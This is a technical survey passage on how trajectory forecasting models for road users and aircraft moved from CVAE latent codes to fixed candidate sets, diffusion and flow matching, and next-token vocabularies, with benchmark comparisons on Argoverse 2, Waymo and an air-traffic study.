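Since AgentFormer appeared in 2021, most leading forecasting models have not drawn latent codes from a learned prior. They output a fixed set of candidate trajectories, turn random noise into trajectories step by step, or pick each agent's next short movement from a vocabulary. During training, a CVAE uses its posterior network to link the one recorded future to a suitable code. Each alternative needs its own way of linking that future to one of the model's possible outputs.

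### A fixed set of candidates

Some decoders take the history and the map and output K trajectories, each with a probability, in a single pass without random sampling. They differ in what makes the K trajectories distinct. MultiPath (2019) starts from anchors, which are typical trajectories found by clustering the training data, and predicts a probability and a correction for each. MTR (2022) uses a transformer decoder with query vectors, each of which represents a typical endpoint and collects information about the map and other agents through attention. QCNet (2023) uses learned queries with no preset meaning and refines their trajectories in a second stage.

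The result is a mixture of Gaussians, like the output of Trajectron++ when it sums over its 25 codes. But maximising the likelihood of such a mixture directly often makes the candidates nearly identical (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*). Most of these forecasters therefore train with a winner-takes-all rule. Only one candidate receives the position loss, as in Social GAN's variety loss, and a second loss term raises that candidate's probability. In MultiPath and MTR, the winner is the candidate whose anchor or typical endpoint is nearest the recording, while in QCNet it is the one whose predicted trajectory is nearest.

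Wu and colleagues show that this rule acts like K-means clustering. For a given input, the best position for each candidate is the average of the recorded futures it wins, just as a K-means centre is the average of its points. K-means covers a spread-out set of points well, but it divides a dense group among several centres.

Suppose a model has 64 candidates. Sixty of them cover driving straight on, with a probability of 1.5% each, and four cover turning, with 2.5% each. If a benchmark allows six forecasts and the model submits its most probable candidates, it submits four turns and two straight paths. These six hold only 13% of the total probability. Among them, turning looks more than three times as likely as going straight, although the model gives turning a probability of only 10%.

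The hard choice of a winner also makes the probabilities unstable. Suppose two candidates end at 0 m and 1 m. A recording that ends at 0.4 m gives them training labels of 1 and 0, and one that ends at 0.6 m reverses the labels. If both candidates are equally probable Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 m, Bayes' rule gives 0.525 and 0.475 for the first recording, and the reverse for the second. These soft labels are the exact posterior of a CVAE with a discrete code. Wu and colleagues use them to correct the probabilities of trained models in a single step. They also propose merging nearby candidates at test time. Both methods reduced displacement errors in several models without retraining.

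*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the assignment rule instead. It produces candidates in order, each depending on the ones before it. It assigns the recorded trajectory to the earliest candidate within a set distance, even if a later one is closer, so training doesn't reward later candidates for repeating an earlier one. On Waymo's validation scenes, this raised mean average precision, which rewards giving high confidence to accurate trajectories, from 0.409 to 0.420. The average error of the closest of six candidates rose slightly, from 0.556 m to 0.570 m.

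### Removing noise in steps

A diffusion model learns to remove added noise. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a recorded future, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy trajectory, the noise level and the history. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Flow matching has a simpler training target. With ε for the noise, Y for the recorded future and s for the progress of generation from 0 to 1, training moves along a straight line:

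x(s) = (1 − s) ε + s Y

The network receives x(s), s and the history, and learns to predict the velocity Y − ε with a squared-error loss. To generate a future, the model draws noise and follows the predicted velocity from s = 0 to s = 1.

A squared-error loss still makes the network predict an average, but the average depends on the point's current position and on s. For the pedestrian who passes an obstacle at −1 m or +1 m with equal probability, the average velocity at s = 0 points towards the obstacle at 0. At s = 0.5, a point at 0.25 m has a probability of 0.73 of being on its way to +1 m, and its average velocity is +0.42. At s = 0.9, a point at 0.25 m is almost certainly on its way to +1 m, and its velocity of 7.5 takes it there in the remaining 0.1. By symmetry, positive noise ends at +1 m and negative noise at −1 m.

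The Gaussian-code CVAE in the earlier example maps its codes to the two outcomes in the same way, but it also had to learn a Gaussian posterior, which lowered its ELBO by 0.64 nats. Flow matching needs no posterior, KL term or selection of a winner, because every recorded future can be the target for any noise.

MID (2022) applies diffusion to pedestrian trajectories, using Trajectron++'s encoder. Leapfrog (2023) replaces most of the denoising steps with an extra network trained to predict a rough set of trajectories. MotionDiffuser (2023) denoises the trajectories of several road users together. Each denoising step can use information from all of them, so if the car's noisy trajectory at the crossing starts to move towards "go", the next step can shift the pedestrians' trajectories towards "wait".

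Diffusion's repeated steps take time, and Zhou and colleagues consider it less suitable than regression for real-time use in a car. In *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026) use a sampler that skips most of the steps and runs up to 100 times faster than their earlier model, which produced only one trajectory per scene. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the samples, because diffusion does not directly give the probability of each manoeuvre.

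### Motion as a vocabulary

Next-token models, such as MotionLM (2023) and SMART (2024), represent movement as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. MotionLM's vocabulary consists of evenly spaced changes in position along each axis, while SMART's consists of templates made by clustering short pieces of recorded motion. At each step, the network predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, SMART matches each piece of the recording to its nearest template, and a classification loss raises that template's probability (Pei, Shi and Shen, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

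The movement chosen at each step resembles a discrete latent code, but its value can be read directly from the recording during training. With a vocabulary of 2,048 half-second movements, an eight-second forecast consists of 16 choices, each carrying up to 7.6 nats of information. Trajectron++ uses a single choice among 25 codes, which carries at most 3.2 nats.

Given the past, SMART draws each agent's token for a step independently, so two agents can make conflicting choices, but each choice covers only a short movement. At the crossing, the car and the pedestrians may all start to move, and each can respond to the others at the next step. AgentFormer's decoder also lets agents react only one step later, but its latent codes fix each agent's random choices for the whole horizon in advance.

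Small errors build up as the model continues from its own output. One remedy, closest-among-top-K training, runs the model and, at each step, picks whichever of its K most likely tokens stays nearest the recorded path. The model then learns to recover from small deviations. In SMART-R1, Pei and colleagues add reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own realism score as the reward, followed by another round of supervised training to keep the model close to recorded behaviour.

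Another weakness is that the classification loss treats a template 10 cm from the truth as just as wrong as one in the opposite direction. *TrajTok* (2025) reduces this problem by smoothing the training labels according to the distances between templates, much as soft labels do for a fixed set of candidates.

### The current leaders

On Argoverse 2, models that output six candidate futures lead single-agent forecasting. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares models without ensembling on the test set. The table shows results for the closest of six forecasts over six seconds, and the time per scene on one Nvidia RTX 4090.

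| Model | ADE | FDE | FDE with probability penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet (2023) | 0.65 m | 1.29 m | 1.91 | 35.6 ms |
| DeMo (2024) | 0.61 m | 1.17 m | 1.84 | not reported |
| DONUT (2025) | 0.63 m | 1.16 m | 1.79 | 126.7 ms |
| MoCAR (2026) | 0.62 m | 1.17 m | 1.83 | 66.8 ms |

The penalty is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest candidate. If all six candidates were equally probable, the penalty would be (5/6)² = 0.69. The four models' penalties are between 0.62 and 0.67, so their probabilities are only slightly better than equal ones, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' analysis.

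DONUT and MoCAR extend each candidate trajectory step by step and look up nearby lanes again as it moves. On the validation scenes where the car turns by at least 45 degrees, their final errors were 2.01 m and 1.99 m, compared with 2.37 m for QCNet. On the other scenes the gap was only 3 cm. The three models differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that step-by-step decoding helps most when the relevant part of the map changes along the path.

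In *IMR*, Wang, Pan and Liu (2026) report that their model ranked first on Argoverse 2 for joint forecasts of several agents. Its joint error, including the probability penalty, was 1.59, against 1.65 for QCNeXt (2023). Without the penalty, QCNeXt had the lower error, at 1.02 m against 1.08 m. IMR's result comes from an ensemble of ten trained copies, and Wang and colleagues say the decoder takes too much computation for real-time use.

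*Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) reports that the Argoverse 2 test futures, which were originally hidden, have been released. Developers can now tune a model on them, so later results on the dataset will need to be read with more caution.

A parallel version of the model from *Mode-as-Sequence* took first place in Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. It predicts six candidate futures, each covering the whole scene and having a single probability. Its average and final errors were 0.77 m and 1.69 m, compared with 0.94 m and 2.15 m for TrajFlow, a flow-matching model.

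Next-token models lead in simulation. Waymo's benchmark asks for 32 versions of the next eight seconds with up to 128 agents, and the realism score measures how well the simulated speeds, distances, collisions and road departures match recorded ones. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) list these scores in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*:

| Model | Method | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | fixed rule | 0.3985 |
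| TrafficBots V1.5 | variational autoencoder | 0.6988 |
| SceneDiffuser | diffusion | 0.7030 |
| VBD | diffusion | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | next-token | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | next-token | 0.7855 |
| Recorded traffic | none | 0.8330 |

The variational model scores close to the diffusion models, and the next-token models score well above both. SMART-R1 was trained on the benchmark's own score, yet its lead over TrajTok is negligible. A high score doesn't guarantee safe driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART model had the highest realism, 0.755, but collided more often than agents that had learned mainly by driving against copies of themselves.

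### A direct test against a CVAE

Benchmark tables compare models that differ in network size, map encoding and training as well as in method. Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) control for size in *FlowATC* by giving each model 1.5 million parameters. The models use about two minutes of radio position reports to predict the next two minutes of flight for aircraft around San Francisco. The CVAE follows Trajectron++. The table gives the horizontal errors of the closest of 20 samples. The last column is the negative log-likelihood of the true final position, estimated from 50 samples.

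| Model | ADE | FDE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | 663 m | 1,241 m | 31.7 |
| Diffusion | 460 m | 828 m | 18.9 |
| Flow matching | 391 m | 686 m | 18.1 |

Flow matching's average error was 41% lower than the CVAE's, and the gap in log-likelihood was larger. But with one sample, flow matching's average error was 1,314 m, little better than a constant-velocity rule (1,344 m) and slightly worse than a recurrent network with a single output (1,305 m). DESIRE's CVAE was also weak with one sample when forecasting road users.

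The CVAE was already about 500 m off at the first predicted step, where the other models had almost no error. Petit and colleagues trace this early error to noise in the decoder's output. Removing the noise made the closest of 20 samples less accurate, because the discrete codes alone produced little variety, so this CVAE made little use of its latent code. AgentFormer, which adds no output noise and has a trained sampler, might not have the same problem.

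The network designs also differ. The diffusion and flow models share one transformer, so the 15% gap between them measures the effect of the training method, though each was trained only once. The CVAE is recurrent, so its worse performance combines the effects of the method and the architecture.

Aircraft are a useful test of how well a model represents separate outcomes, since a plane may turn or continue depending on instructions that its track doesn't reveal. But the models forecast each aircraft without considering its neighbours, so the study can't show which method would keep forecasts for a car and two pedestrians consistent with one another.

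### Four points of comparison

| | Probabilities | Consistency between agents | Speed | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | exact with a few discrete codes, otherwise by sampling | depends on a decoder that uses all agents' codes | one decoder run per future | needs a balance between two loss terms, and the code may collapse |
| Fixed candidates | one per candidate, but often uninformative | good if each candidate is a whole scene | one pass for all candidates | stable, but may produce near-duplicates |
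| Diffusion and flow matching | estimated from many samples | agents can interact at every denoising step | often 20 to 100 network passes | plain regression |
| Next-token | exact for each step, estimated for a whole manoeuvre | agents react at the next token | one pass per token | plain classification, then correction of accumulated errors |

Adversarial training, the CVAE's early rival, has little presence among the current leaders.

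Fixed candidates have the clearest speed advantage. *LAMP* (2026) times MTR at 33.8 ms per scene on one graphics card. In the aircraft study, the small diffusion model took 119.7 ms to produce 20 samples with 100 steps, while a flow model almost five times its size took 67 ms with 20 steps. The two studies used different cards and tasks, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

### Where latent codes remain

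CVAEs are still in use where researchers have little data or want to study a particular behaviour. For *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used drones to film a merging section of road in Nanjing for a year. They recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around them. In 79.4% of these lane changes, at least one driver in the target lane refused to yield, compared with 21.7% of voluntary lane changes at the same site.

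Their forecaster first predicts whether the driver behind will yield, then uses that prediction to guide a CVAE and a transformer decoder. Its displacement errors were more than 10% lower than those of earlier models. They credit the yielding module for this improvement, so the result isn't evidence that a CVAE suits small datasets better than the alternatives.

Other kinds of model also use latent codes, often for a different purpose. Neumeier and colleagues compress three seconds of highway traffic into one entry of a learned codebook, which conditions a diffusion model that generates accelerations and turning rates. The autoencoder, a CVQ-VAE, is not a CVAE despite the similar name, because it reconstructs the observed scene and has no access to the future. The entry therefore describes that scene, and the variety in the predictions comes from the diffusion noise. The diffusion model receives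 nothing else about the scene, so any two scenes with the same entry get the same distribution of accelerations and turning rates, apart from an adjustment for how unusual each scene is.

MoCAR uses a variational autoencoder to compress each 1.5-second segment of motion into a code of 24 numbers. Its decoder predicts these codes one after another without randomness, and six learned vectors produce the six candidate futures. Here the KL term keeps the code space smooth enough for the decoder to cope with slightly wrong codes, and removing it raised the final error from 1.17 m to 1.29 m.

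Lu and colleagues give each simulated agent a Gaussian code of four numbers, one each for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Unlike AgentFormer's codes, these have meanings chosen in advance, and a user can set them. A formula computes the posterior from the agent's recorded behaviour, so the model needs no posterior network. A flow-matching model generates the motion. In an early version, the speed channel unintentionally rewarded low speeds, and 76% of the agents steered using that channel stalled. The final version scored 0.7145 for realism, between the two diffusion models in the table above.

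In *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) search for a code instead of sampling one. Their autoencoder encodes a trajectory, given the scene, as three tokens of three bits each. A planner tries all eight values of the first token, keeps the one whose decoded trajectory best meets its goal, and repeats this for the next token. This takes 24 decoder runs instead of the 512 needed to try every combination. The method suits a car choosing its own path, but it gives no probabilities for what other road users will do.

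### What survives of AgentFormer

Current models represent a scene much as AgentFormer does. IMR treats every agent at every observed step as a separate element. Next-token models use one token per agent for each short interval and, like AgentFormer's decoder, predict all agents' motion forward in time together.

AgentFormer's single attention operation over all agents and times is much less common. SMART-R1 and MoCAR use separate layers for an agent's own past, the map and the other agents, so, like the earlier STAR model, they don't need AgentFormer's two sets of weights.

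Later models have mostly dropped the Gaussian codes and the separately trained sampler, but they keep the sampler's main idea of producing a fixed number of futures and training on the error of the closest one. MTR and QCNet do this within a single network that also outputs probabilities. IMR extends the idea by combining a loss on the best candidate for each agent with one on the best candidate for the whole scene, as Weng and colleagues did to train Joint AgentFormer. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, the scene loss alone missed some outcomes, and the per-agent loss alone gave varied but less accurate trajectories.
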